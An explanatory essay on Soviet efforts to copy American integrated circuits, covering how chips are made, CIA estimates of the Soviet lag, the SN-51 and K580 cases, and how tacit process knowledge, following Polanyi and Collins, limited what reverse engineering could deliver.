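# Tacit process knowledge and why copied chip designs did not give the Soviet Union production capability

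## How chips are made and what the Soviet Union copied

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon that holds a complete electronic circuit, including transistors, which switch or amplify a current, other components, and the wiring between them. Engineers at two American firms, Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor, made the first ones between 1958 and 1960. The Soviet Union began trying to catch up almost at once, and for the next quarter century its electronics industry relied heavily on reverse engineering, or working back from a finished product to its design. Soviet engineers obtained American chips, opened them and built parts that did the same job.

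Many of these copies worked, but they came years after the originals and in much smaller numbers. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a partly redacted CIA intelligence assessment, predicted that the gap would widen. This seems surprising, since the country had samples, able physicists and a whole ministry for electronics. How far a country can get with other people's designs also matters today, because the United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

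### One wafer through the factory

Factories already made transistors in batches when the integrated circuit appeared. They formed many identical transistors on one slice of silicon or germanium, cut the slice up, put each transistor in its own case and sold them to equipment makers, who wired them together again on a board. *Зеленоград* (Malashevich, 2019), a history of the main Soviet chip centre by one of its veterans, traces the integrated circuit to people who found this absurd and asked why the transistors could not stay together on the slice. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working version in 1958, but he used germanium and joined the parts with fine gold wires, and nobody could have wired a large circuit that way.

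Robert Noyce at Fairchild used the planar process instead. In a planar circuit, all the parts lie in the surface of flat silicon under a protective oxide, and a thin metal film on top connects them. Yury Nosov, who designed diodes in Soviet industry from the 1950s, ranks Noyce above Kilby for using this process in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Yury R. Nosov* (2013). Nosov says that ideas for integrated circuits had existed since 1952, but that only the planar process turned them into an industry.

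Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, describes how American factories made chips in the 1980s. The manufacturer starts with a long crystal of very pure silicon, slices it into wafers and polishes them. The wafers are discs about a millimetre thick and, at that time, were usually 3 to 6 inches across. Many chips are made on each wafer at once.

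The wafer is heated in an oven, where a thin layer of silicon dioxide grows on its surface. Workers coat the oxide with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. In the next step, lithography, light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the circuit, and prints that pattern in the photoresist. The printing is repeated across the wafer until several hundred copies of the pattern cover it. Developing the photoresist, much like developing a photograph, washes it away in chosen places and uncovers the oxide. Acid then etches through the uncovered oxide, opening small windows to the silicon.

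The factory dopes the silicon through these windows, adding atoms of phosphorus or boron that change how the material conducts. It can bake the wafers in an atmosphere that contains the impurity, which is called diffusion, or fire charged atoms into the surface, a more precise method called ion implantation. A transistor consists of a few such doped regions side by side.

The cycle of oxide, printing, etching and doping repeats for the next layer with a new mask. Each pattern must line up with the ones beneath it, and engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay. According to Webre, the patterns must align to within millionths of an inch. When the silicon layers are complete, the factory deposits one or more layers of metal, usually aluminium, to connect the components, and adds metal pads for attaching wires later.

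An automatic tester now checks each circuit on the wafer in turn and marks the ones that fail. The share that works is the yield. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is the piece of silicon for one chip.

Even cutting wafers into chips could hold up production, regardless of the circuits on them. Alexander Shokin, a laser engineer and the son and namesake of the Soviet electronics minister, describes a case in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alexander Shokin* (2013). Soviet plants moved from 40-millimetre to 76-millimetre wafers around 1975 and 1976. The larger wafers were also thicker, and scratching them with a diamond and snapping them along the scratch now ruined too many chips, so Shokin developed a laser to do the scratching.

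The dies that pass go into packages. Workers fix each die in place, run hair-thin wires from its pads to the metal pins of the package, seal the package and test the chip again. *Looking inside a vintage Soviet TTL logic integrated circuit* (2020), a blog post about a 1980s chip from the clock of a Soyuz spacecraft, includes a microscope photograph of a wired die. The die appears as a pinkish rectangle under white metal wiring, with the bond wires leaving from its edges.

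### What it means to have a chip

A state can have a foreign chip in three senses. It may have a sample, which its engineers can test, use and open. It may have the layout, which is the set of shapes on each layer that make up the circuit. Or it may be able to manufacture chips that last, in quantity and at a tolerable cost.

The layout enters the factory through the masks, and nearly everything else on the production line belongs to the process. Webre notes that the same lines commonly made both microprocessors and memories, though not at the same time, and describes the work as more chemical than mechanical or electronic manufacturing. A plant that changes products therefore changes its masks and keeps most of its ovens, acids and routines. But a plant with a perfect set of masks for someone else's chip still needs a process recipe, the ordered steps and machine settings (times, temperatures,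 gas flows, doses) that turn a blank wafer into chips. It also needs suitable materials and machines, and people with working knowledge, some of which is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down.

Soviet designers reproduced the function of Intel's 8080A, an American processor of the early 1970s, in the K580, the best-known Soviet microprocessor, but they redrew a good part of the layout. Many people nevertheless took the K580 for an exact clone. Zeptobars' *KR580IK80A* (2012), a set of photographs of an opened chip from this series, shows different wiring routes and differently placed pads, with the thinnest lines 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Zeptobars' *Reverse-engineering of KR580VM80A / i8080 is complete!* (2015) reports the 4,758 transistors found in a later reconstruction of the full circuit, which revealed no instruction code that differed from Intel's.

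Photographs don't show why they did so, but American and Soviet sources give much the same reason. The CIA judged that the Soviets "adapted the US designs to Soviet fabrication processes". Malashevich and Malashevich, writing from the Soviet side in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, say that exact copies were impossible because materials, technologies and equipment differed. "Copy" therefore covers a range of parts, from near-duplicates to those that only behaved like the original when plugged into the same socket.

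### The copying programme

The elder Alexander Shokin, a metalworking specialist who had run the industrial side of the wartime radar council, built the Soviet chip industry. In 1961 he became chairman of a new State Committee on Electronic Technology. The committee had research institutes, but the plants answered to regional authorities. In 1965 it became the Ministry of Electronics Industry and took over the plants. Shokin ran the industry for almost 25 years in all.

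The Soviet microelectronics industry was centred on Zelenograd, a satellite town outside Moscow first planned for light industry. A decree of 8 August 1962 assigned the town to microelectronics. Shokin had sought Nikita Khrushchev's support for small electronics in May, with a carefully rehearsed visit to a Leningrad design bureau where Khrushchev was shown a desktop computer and a radio that fitted in the ear. The bureau was led by Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, two American engineers who had emigrated to the Soviet bloc and used the names Staros and Berg. Some popular accounts credit them with founding the industry, but Shokin's son told the Computer History Museum that they had no part in the planar process. Sarant had left the United States in 1950, before anyone had made an integrated circuit.

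Zelenograd paired research institutes with experimental plants. Two of these plants, Mikron and Angstrem, made chips. Elma produced special materials and Elion made production equipment, while Planar, an enterprise in Minsk, became the main source of lithography machines. By early 1971 the Zelenograd centre employed 12,800 people. The ministry deliberately covered this range because it had to supply nearly everything itself. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, kept the Soviet industry out of the international trade in materials and machines, and Malashevich and Malashevich write that the intelligence services smuggled in too little for production.

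The Soviet chip industry largely followed American products in choosing what to make. Nosov told the Computer History Museum that the policy throughout was to catch up with American samples, and that in the early years the country competed only in devices for military equipment, because the leadership did not think it could do everything. Soviet designs got less attention. In 1962 a plant in Riga began supplying the R12-2, a germanium circuit of Soviet design, but according to Malashevich the minister knew of it and considered it unimportant.

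According to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), Shokin looked instead to the SN-51, an early Texas Instruments circuit that the engineer Boris Malin had brought home from a year in Pennsylvania. Malin led the microelectronics department at Pulsar, a Moscow institute. The younger Shokin recalled that Malin was assigned in 1962 to make a planar circuit and succeeded in 1965, though he cautioned that he would have to check the dates. If his dates are right, the first Soviet planar circuit came about three years after Texas Instruments began series production of the SN-51 family in 1962.

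Nosov also dates the Soviet planar process to 1963–65, and defends the delay on the grounds that by then the ministry had both the method and the machines to equip its plants for it. The institute behind Mikron began by reproducing Texas Instruments' first standard series. It later developed a range of logic chips, the small circuits from which engineers assemble larger machines, for the S-300 air defence system and the Ryad family of computers. Another Soviet logic family, the 500 series, corresponded to Motorola's 10000 series.

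The argument for copying was already familiar when microprocessors arrived in the 1970s. According to CPU Shack's *The Soviet CMOS 8085 CPU* (2022), the leadership's advisers reasoned that the Eastern bloc had started late and should therefore copy processors that others had already developed. There were exceptions. American evaluators judged the K587 to be a Soviet design, and in 1979 a Zelenograd institute produced a 16-bit single-chip computer with an original architecture.

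### How far behind the copies were

In March 1985 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was four to six years behind the United States in microprocessors and three to five years behind in semiconductor memory. Its analysts had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, and for nine copies they compared the date the Soviet version first appeared with the date the American model did.

| American model | Soviet copy | First Soviet year | Lag in years |
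|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 3002 | K589 | 1977 | 3 |
| Intel 8080A | K580 | 1978 | 5 |
| General Instrument CP-1600 | K581 | 1979 | 4 |
| Texas Instruments SBP-0400 | K582 | 1979 | 4 |
| AMD 2901 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 |
| Intel 8085 | designation unknown to the CIA | 1983 | 7 |
| Intel 8088 | designation unknown to the CIA | 1983 | 4 |

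The nine lags average about five years. The average is four years for the copies of 1977–79 and six for those of 1981–83, but this doesn't show that the lag grew. By the CIA's dates, eight of the nine originals came out between 1973 and 1977, so a copy of one of them that appeared in the 1980s was bound to have a long lag.

When choosing which designs to copy, Soviet engineers favoured bit-slice processors, which divide the work of a single-chip processor among several simpler chips. They did so even in types of circuit for which Western and Japanese firms thought the approach inefficient. The CIA's analysts attributed this to weak production, because a single-chip processor demands more of the equipment and of the whole fabrication process. If they were right, weak production was already limiting which American designs were worth copying.

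These figures are intelligence estimates based on Soviet catalogues, published literature and other sources. The analysts compared when equivalent civilian products were first delivered, but a first delivery can be a handful of parts. The CIA acknowledged this limitation and thought that the American lead would be at least several years longer if it could include volume and quality in the comparison.

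Zelenograd's veterans recall a smaller lag. Malashevich and Malashevich put the centre between zero and three years behind for the whole period from 1964 to 1980. Their strongest evidence is from memory chips. Intel brought out a 4-kilobit chip in 1974 and Angstrem in 1975. Intel followed with a 16-kilobit chip in 1977 and Angstrem in early 1978, and both had 64-kilobit chips on the market at almost the same time in 1979. The CIA believed that the Soviets probably had 64-kilobit memory in sample production "by the early 1980s". Boris Malashevich is hardly neutral, since he coordinated microprocessor development at the ministry from 1979 to 1991, according to Malashevich (2017), in *55 лет инновационному Центру микроэлектроники в Зеленограде*. But some of the disagreement may arise because the sources date different events. Angstrem was an experimental plant, and a chip could exist there well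 before the ordinary factories produced it.

Both sides agree that Soviet output of integrated circuits lagged far behind foreign levels, and the veterans say the country lacked the money to expand its mass-production plants. It had plenty of designs, since Zelenograd had developed 1,020 types of circuit by 1975. The CIA blamed the wider lag mostly on organisation: rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, quotas that came before quality, and design bureaus whose products sometimes had to go back for redesign because the factory could not make them. The last of these problems comes closest to explaining the delay in production. If the veterans' dates are right, Soviet engineers could have a working memory chip within about a year of Intel, so almost all of the delay came between that chip and a factory able to make it by the million.

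## What taking a chip apart reveals

Soviet engineers could learn a good deal by taking an American chip apart. With a microscope, some acids and enough patience, a team can recover the circuit and most of the layout of any chip from the 1960s or 1970s, and specialist firms still take apart new chips, including the latest Chinese ones. But large parts of the process recipe leave no mark on the silicon, and the layout suits only a factory about as precise as the one that first used it.

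### From the package to new masks

Before opening the chip, engineers wire it into a test circuit and measure its supply voltages, its speed and its output for each combination of inputs, at high and low temperatures. For a simple logic chip, these measurements are enough to determine its function.

To examine a chip, engineers open its package. They remove a metal or ceramic lid with a blade or a grinding wheel, and dissolve moulded plastic with hot nitric or sulphuric acid. This exposes the die, so they can measure it, count its pads and see how the maker attached the wires. If they leave the wires in place, the chip still runs under the microscope, and they can pick up signals from the metal lines with fine probes.

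Next, the engineers photograph the die, piecing together overlapping pictures if it is too large for one frame. On an early planar chip with a single layer of metal, one view from above shows almost everything, because silicon dioxide is transparent. The oxide's colour also varies with its thickness, like that of an oil film on water, so an engineer can estimate the thickness by eye using a colour chart.

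The team strips the die layer by layer to see what the metal covers. One acid removes the aluminium and another the oxide, and the team photographs the surface after each. This destroys the die, so they need several samples. They grind one at a shallow angle, which stretches a layer a micrometre thick into a visible band, and apply a stain that colours the silicon according to its doping. The edge of the stain shows how deep the doping goes. Probes pressed on the surface measure its resistance, which gives a rough figure for the amount of phosphorus or boron. From the 1970s, a well-equipped laboratory could get a better figure by sputtering the surface away with a beam of ions and counting the dopant atoms at each depth.

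Tracing the circuit is slow but reliable. The engineers mark every transistor on the photographs, follow every wire and redraw the circuit as a diagram. They can then check whether the sample behaves as the diagram predicts.

The last step is to draw new masks, but the shapes photographed on the die differ in size from those on the original masks. Acid etches sideways under the photoresist as well as downwards, and a dopant spreads sideways under the edge of the oxide, typically about four-fifths as far as it sinks. If the original mask opened a window 5 micrometres wide and the dopant went 2 micrometres deep, the finished region is about 8 micrometres wide. A copyist who traces that region and opens an 8-micrometre window will get a region more than 11 micrometres wide. The copyist has to subtract the spread first, but the amount depends on the copyist's own process and can't be known until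 that process exists.

### One structure, many recipes

A team that takes a chip apart can recover the circuit, the approximate layout, the thickness of the layers and some of the doping. It can also work out part of the order of steps, since each layer must have been added after the one beneath it. But the photoresist, cleaning baths and furnace gases are gone. Nothing on the die shows how pure the gases were, how long a wafer could wait between steps, or how far a temperature could drift before the chips failed.

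Some manufacturing steps change how a part behaves without changing its shape. Nosov, the diode designer, told the Computer History Museum that his laboratory dropped hot silicon into liquid nitrogen. The sudden cooling shortened the time that stray charge lasted in the crystal, so the diodes switched faster. A competitor who opened one and examined it under an ordinary microscope would have seen no sign of this step.

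Even the steps that leave a clear trace can leave the same trace in different ways, and the doping step shows why. In a furnace, dopant atoms wander into the silicon to a typical depth L that depends on the time t and on a diffusion coefficient D:

L ≈ 2√(Dt), with D = D₀ exp(−E/kT)

Here D₀ is a constant of the dopant, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy an atom needs to move through the crystal, about 3.5 electronvolts for boron and for phosphorus. The depth determines only the product Dt. Because D rises steeply with temperature, one hour at 1,200 °C gives the same depth as about seven and a half hours at 1,100 °C. The dopant also moves again whenever a later step heats the wafer, so the final depth reflects the sum of Dt over every hot step. Three hot steps have six settings, a temperature and a time for each, but a copyist can measure only roughly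 two numbers from the finished region, the depth and the concentration at the surface.

Many combinations of settings fit those two numbers, but they don't work equally well in a factory. The short, hot recipe gets more wafers through a furnace, but an error of a few minutes in loading matters much more than in the long one. By the same formula, a furnace that runs 10 degrees too hot at 1,100 °C makes the doped region about 11 per cent deeper. The original maker learned which combination tolerates a plant's normal variation by trying several and discarding most of them. The chip doesn't show the discarded combinations either, or the faults that the maker found and fixed along the way.

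Soviet engineers had to invent recipes even when they were copying. An engineer's memoir on the Russian history site computer-museum.ru describes a new domestic method for diffusing phosphorus from a liquid source, phosphorus trichloride. The method was developed at Pulsar and introduced at a plant in 1964 for low-power transistors and, apparently, the first Soviet solid-state circuits. The American chip at Pulsar could show that a region contained phosphorus, but not which compound had supplied it, because phosphorus atoms in silicon are the same whatever their source.

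Hybrid circuits, in which separate transistors sit on a small ceramic plate with printed resistors and wiring, are a clearer case because the copyists had even less to go on. The Zelenograd institute behind Angstrem began work on them in 1964. Boris Malashevich's history of the Zelenograd centre in a Russian trade journal, Малашевич (2007), quotes the institute's first director, V. S. Sergeev, who recalled that they had no technical literature, only a photograph of IBM's circuits. Foreign firms kept the composition of the printing pastes especially secret, so the institute had to develop the design, materials, process and equipment from scratch. The resulting circuits worked like IBM's but were made differently. Foreign firms adjusted the printed resistors to their exact values by sandblasting a little material away, while the institute used a laser, which Malashevich believes nobody had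 done before. The younger Shokin, who visited as a schoolboy or student, also told the Computer History Museum that Angstrem's engineers had developed laser trimming themselves and built the laser.

American engineers faced the same limits when they examined Soviet chips. According to Малашевич, Americans had put the Soviet lag in microelectronics at eight years in 1976, but after studying several Soviet chips in 1979 they cut the estimate to between two and two and a half. That was much shorter than the lag the CIA later estimated from delivery dates. A few good chips show that a factory can make them, but not how many bad ones it threw away in the process or how many good ones it makes in a month.

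Samples can also make an industry look worse than it is if its best parts never reach the people who open them. Flamm (2024), in a review of *Chip War*, points out that the CIA's comparison left out laboratory models and parts for military systems. He adds that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, rated Soviet microelectronics more highly than the CIA did. In the mid-1980s, the NSA found Soviet bugs in electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. The bugs dated back to the mid-1970s, and their circuits reportedly impressed the agency's engineers.

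### Three months for the SN-51

The Soviet attempt to copy the SN-51 was an early and thorough test of the approach. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a popular history of the chip industry, describes how the attempt began, and CPU Shack reproduces the passage. In Miller's account, Malin had just returned with the chip in his luggage. Shokin called him and other engineers into his office, looked at the chip through a microscope and ordered them to copy it "one-for-one", without any deviation, in three months.

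The targets were the first six chips in the Texas Instruments family, all logic gates or flip-flops (circuits that hold a single bit). Chips of this type cost more than $400 each when they first came out. Malin's department at Pulsar opened the samples, copied the pattern of transistors and resistors, and studied the structure of each region under a microscope. It recorded its findings in working drawings and technical documents.

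Manufacturing the chip was harder. The department went through the planar process, counted more than 300 separate operations and concluded that it would have to master all of them from scratch. About 250 people worked on this, including the staff of a workshop set up for the purpose. They put most of their effort into lithography fine enough for the pattern, but also built automatic units that washed the wafers, spread the photoresist and grew the oxide. It took from 1962 to 1965 to get pilot production going at Pulsar. In 1967 a plant in Fryazino, near Moscow, began preparing to manufacture the chips, by then known as the 110 series, and real production started there only in 1969.

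According to a collectors' site that doesn't name its source documents, Shokin set a three-month limit, but the pilot line alone took twelve times as long. Three months, if that was the limit, may have been enough to redraw six small circuits.

Russian accounts support parts of Miller's story. Malashevich dates Malin's departure for the United States to August 1961 and the announcement of the SN-51 to October 1961, so Malin could well have brought one home a year later. The younger Shokin's dates for Malin's task also match those of the pilot work. However, Malashevich does not mention a three-month order. The order may be genuine, but it is safer to treat it as an anecdote than as a plan that anyone followed.

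The Russian sources differ more from Miller on where the decision came from. Miller's passage describes Malin as a returning student, but according to Malashevich he had run Pulsar's integrated-circuit department since early 1961. The institute had been working on germanium circuits since 1959 and, like Texas Instruments, changed to planar silicon once it saw that germanium had no future. Malin travelled with two colleagues specifically to study the planar process. One of them was Alexander Trutko. Nosov told the Computer History Museum that Trutko persuaded the ministry to adopt the new process, after which Shokin turned sharply towards it. (Nosov places Trutko's ten months at Stanford University in 1960, so one of the two dates must be wrong.) Nosov said Trutko brought back less technical detail than conviction that the planar process was the one to develop. Preparations for an industry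 were also under way before anyone in Moscow could have seen an SN-51. Malashevich has found that Shokin wrote an institute for molecular electronics, with production space, into a government decree of 1 August 1961.

Flamm observes that Miller attributes the copying strategy to the poor judgement of a single powerful official. Malashevich instead blames the ministry's customers, who he says forced the industry to reproduce foreign parts and so kept it permanently behind. Neither account is disinterested or complete. Malashevich is defending his own industry, and a minister who controlled the laboratories and later the plants had considerable power to resist his customers.

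The 1969 date refers to the copies of the SN-51 made at Fryazino. Zelenograd had produced planar chips of another kind four years earlier. The team that became Mikron started in borrowed rooms, where, according to the younger Shokin's interview with the Computer History Museum, it learned the planar process by making one of Pulsar's transistors, a much simpler product than a circuit. In 1965 Mikron began producing its first chip, the Irtysh, using the process developed at Pulsar. The process was therefore good enough to move to a second site, at least on the scale of an experimental plant. The gap between American production of the SN-51 family in 1962 and Soviet production in 1969 also includes the two years from the end of the pilot work in 1965 to the start of preparations at Fryazino in 1967. Planning and the need for buildings probably caused some of the delay.

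The later history of the 110 series shows that the process was worth much more than the copied design. Texas Instruments later added ten circuits to its family. The Soviet series adopted only three of them, but it gained eleven others that had no American counterpart, mostly gates with different numbers of inputs. Once the production line was running, designing a new gate for it took little work. The original six circuits were nearly obsolete by the time they appeared. By 1970 several Soviet factories had mastered a more useful type of logic chip, though CPU Shack reports that the 110 series stayed in production until 1991.

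### A layout assumes its maker's precision

Even a perfect set of masks would not have helped much in a less precise factory. A metal contact has to land inside the doped region it connects to, but the printed layers never line up perfectly, so the designer leaves a margin around the contact. The necessary width depends on the overlay error of the plant that will make the chip. The designer has no reason to make the margin wider than that, because wider margins make the die larger and more expensive.

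As a made-up example, suppose that the masks move to another plant and that the layout can tolerate a misalignment of up to 2 micrometres in either direction along one axis. A larger misalignment ruins the die. Suppose also that six layers have to align, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero.

| Standard deviation of overlay error (micrometres) | Dies lost per aligned layer | Dies lost over six layers |
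|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.006% | 0.04% |
| 1.0 | 4.6% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 70% |

Both plants use identical masks, but in the first the margin is four standard deviations and overlay hardly matters. In the second it is two, so each layer aligns well enough 95.4 per cent of the time, and six in a row do so about 76 per cent of the time (0.954 to the sixth power). If errors along the other axis are just as large and just as harmful, the second plant's loss rises from 24 to 43 per cent. In practice, a machine that prints a whole wafer in one exposure shifts all its dies together, so the plant would lose entire wafers at a time.

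The second plant can either halve its overlay error, which requires better machines and masks, or redraw the layout with margins of 4 micrometres and accept a larger die. Redrawing is quicker for a plant that can't buy better machines.

A chip's layout also depends on the electrical properties of the process it was designed for. In the type of transistor used in most early microprocessors, the current depends on the transistor's width and length, which the layout sets, and on the thickness of its oxide and the doping beneath it, which the process sets. If the copyist's oxide is thicker than the original maker's, a transistor of the same shape passes less current. A gate that balances one transistor against another may then switch slowly or fail to switch, and the copyist has to change the transistors' shapes to fix it.

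### The K580, and another copy of the same chip

The K580's designers needed a processor that would fit into an 8080A's place in a circuit and run its programs, so they had to keep the pins, the voltages and the logic. They were free to change the shapes on the die, and the CIA called the result a close but not exact copy. Coarser printing can hardly be the only reason for the changes, because the thinnest lines on the Soviet die are about as wide as the figure usually given for Intel's process. Other possible causes are overlay, the properties of the transistors and the Soviet plant's usual practices. No published document from the designers shows which of these mattered most.

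Adapting a design to another process doesn't always make it worse. Kamil Valiev, who directed the institute behind Mikron, took some chips of the 500 series, the Soviet counterpart of a Motorola family, to Motorola in the early 1970s. According to Malashevich, who relied on a colleague's reminiscence, the company's specialists tested the chips and agreed that they were faster than Motorola's and that the technology behind them was good. Both men admired the institute, so the story may be exaggerated, but it is plausible because a chip's speed depends on the process as well as the circuit.

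Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a Californian chipmaker founded by former Fairchild staff in 1969, copied the same Intel processor as the Soviets did, the 8080. AMD began its version, the Am9080, without a licence. Engineers photographed an early Intel chip and reconstructed the circuit diagram from several hundred pictures, much as a Soviet team would have done. Intel put the 8080 on sale in 1974 (the CIA dates the 8080A to 1973), and AMD followed with its copy in 1975. Intel licensed AMD under an agreement the two companies signed in 1976. The Soviet copy, the K580, appeared in 1978, about three years after AMD's.

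AMD had no better access to Intel's recipe than anyone else who opened the package, but it didn't need the recipe because it was already making similar chips in its own plant. Its engineers could fit the recovered circuit to design rules they used every day, and when something went wrong, they had a working production line for comparison.

The process may not account for the whole three years. AMD also bought its machines and chemicals from the same suppliers as Intel, hired from the same pool of engineers, and stood to lose customers if it was late. Some of the delay could also come from a late decision to copy rather than slow production, because the dates of first appearance don't show when the Soviet team started.

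The R12-2, the germanium circuit made in Riga, offers a closer comparison because its design came from within the Soviet Union, where everyone faced the same embargo and planning system. Malashevich now traces the design to a Leningrad institute where Yevgeny Lyakhovich was developing an aircraft computer. The Leningrad team designed the circuit around the process that the city's Svetlana plant already used for a family of germanium transistors, and the Riga factory made transistors by the same process. Lyakhovich recalled that he and two colleagues travelled to Riga in the spring of 1961 with some samples, drew the structure in chalk on a blackboard and explained the technology aloud. The electrical parameters and the methods for measuring them fit on one sheet of paper.

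Lyakhovich estimated that Riga made 500 of the circuits that year and 15,000 in 1962. If Lyakhovich is roughly right, Riga gained more within two years from a chalk drawing and a conversation than Pulsar did from a complete set of drawings. The people in the room in Riga already knew how to carry out nearly every step the drawing called for, and they could ask about the rest. However, Yury Osokin, Riga's chief designer, remembered the circuit's origins differently. A simple germanium gate was also far easier to make than a planar silicon chip.

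## Process recipes and knowledge that is not written down

A planar silicon chip had a far longer recipe than Riga's germanium circuit. Malin's department had counted more than 300 operations for the SN-51, nearly all with their own settings.

The recipe for growing a single layer of oxide can fill a page. It specifies the acids that clean the wafers, how long the wafers may wait before they enter the furnace, and how fast their holder slides in. It also sets the temperature, the flow of oxygen or steam, the heating time and the rate of cooling. An operator then measures the oxide's thickness and compares it with a target. The recipe includes maintenance as well, because a worn furnace tube can change the result even when all the instrument readings are normal.

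Engineers can write down all these settings, and Soviet plants did, but the settings depend on one another. Even with only one setting per operation, 300 operations have 44,850 pairs of settings, any of which might interact. Most don't, but nobody can tell which ones do by reading the list. *Managing Complex Production Processes*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, calls processes "nondecomposable" when engineers cannot easily optimise them by controlling each step separately.

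### How one furnace step spoils a later step

The transistors in the SN-51 have a thin middle layer called the base. A factory can make it by diffusing boron into the silicon, then diffusing phosphorus into the same area less deeply. The base is the boron-doped silicon left beneath the phosphorus, so its width is the difference between the two depths.

The phosphorus step also heats the boron and drives it deeper. Because depth grows with the square root of Dt, the squares of the depths from successive hot steps add up. Suppose the first step alone takes the boron to 1.32 micrometres and the second takes the phosphorus to 1.5 micrometres. The boron then ends up at √(1.32² + 1.5²), or 2.0 micrometres, and the base is 0.5 micrometres wide.

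If the first furnace, set to 1,100 °C, runs 10 degrees too hot, the boron diffuses 11 per cent deeper in that step, to 1.47 micrometres.

| | Final boron depth (micrometres) | Phosphorus depth (micrometres) | Base width (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| First furnace 10 degrees too hot | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Same error, second step about 60% longer | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

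The error makes the base 20 per cent wider. The time charge takes to cross the base rises with the square of the width, so it grows by more than 40 per cent and the transistor becomes slower. An engineer who notices this can lengthen the phosphorus step until the base is 0.5 micrometres wide again, and the transistor may then pass its electrical test.

But dopants also spread sideways, so after the correction the boron reaches about a third of a micrometre further on each side than the layout assumed. A misalignment that used to be harmless can now join two regions that should stay apart. The fault looks like bad lithography, so engineers will probably start by checking the wrong machine.

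This simplified example assumes that boron and phosphorus move at the same rate and do not affect each other. In real silicon, a heavy dose of phosphorus speeds up the boron beneath it, so engineers copying the process would have to discover that interaction too.

### Three years for a second layer of metal

With one layer of metal, the wires on a chip cannot cross. Designers have to route them around each other or pass one under another through a doped strip of silicon, and both solutions take up space. A second layer of metal lets wires cross. The factory lays down the first aluminium wires, covers them with oxide, cuts small windows where the layers should connect, and adds more aluminium on top.

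The Svetlana plant in Leningrad needed about three years to make this work. The plant was already experienced, having developed the main planar steps between 1964 and 1966, put planar transistors into mass production by about 1968, and started on integrated circuits around 1970. Victor Tsvetov, who developed manufacturing processes there from the 1950s, discusses the delay in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Victor Tsvetov* (2013). He blamed it on the oxide between the two metal layers, which the second layer broke through, and on dust, calling even a single particle a "killer".

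Tsvetov gave the interview in English some forty years later, and the transcript is garbled at this point. It mentions thermally grown oxide, which can't be right for the layer between the metals. Factories grow oxide on silicon at around 1,000 °C, but aluminium melts at 660 °C, and where it touches silicon the two melt together at 577 °C. So the insulating oxide has to be deposited at a much lower temperature, from a gas or by sputtering. Such oxide is usually less dense and more likely to contain pinholes. If the second layer of aluminium fills a pinhole, it short-circuits the wires.

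Each obvious remedy creates another problem. Depositing the oxide at a higher temperature makes it denser, but the heat also raises small bumps on the aluminium that can pierce the oxide from below. Thicker oxide covers the bumps, but it makes the windows deeper, and the second metal layer may thin and crack at their edges. An engineer who opened an American chip with two metal layers could see the order of the layers, but still had to find a temperature, a thickness and a window shape that worked together.

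Tsvetov estimated that Soviet industry took two or three years to get from a finished design to mass production, against perhaps half a year in the United States. He named several causes, including organisation, the supply of pure chemicals and gases, and clean rooms. Secrecy between Soviet plants does not explain the delay. Tsvetov told the Computer History Museum that the plants did not compete, and colleagues in Kiev and Minsk showed him their production lines and even their process documents. Svetlana's designers stayed with a new product until the factory reached an agreed yield.

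### Polanyi, Collins and Bohn

The idea that people know things they have not written down comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who worked in Britain and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A rider who begins to tip over steers into the fall, and for a given lean, the curvature of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it does not stop a beginner from falling off.

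Polanyi also had a political purpose. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared governments would try to plan science, as the Soviet Union did and some British scientists wanted to. Polanyi argued that if the knowledge that matters is personal, no ministry can possess it, and scientists should be left to run their own affairs. This calls for care in applying the idea to Soviet industry, because his argument assumed from the start that planners would fail.

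The sociologist Harry Collins turned the idea into something researchers could study. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed scientists who were trying to build a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built one of the simpler type could build another in a few days. It also either worked or did not, which made it a clear test of whether the necessary knowledge had reached its builders.

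Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later visited five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Two respondents had tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

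People who had built the laser could not always say which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

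Collins did not have Polanyi in mind when he wrote the study. A referee pointed out the connection, and he added the term afterwards.

Collins's second case involved Russian knowledge that Western laboratories lacked. A group at Moscow State University had reported for some 20 years that sapphire had a remarkably high quality factor, up to 400 million at room temperature. The quality factor measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. Physicists wanted such crystals for mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors, but no Western group could reproduce the result (Collins, 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*).

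The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum, make it ring, and time how quickly the ringing fades. Energy that leaks into the thread or the clamp makes the crystal look worse than it is. In 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The physicist returned in 1999, and the group obtained a high value in June after another week of work. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

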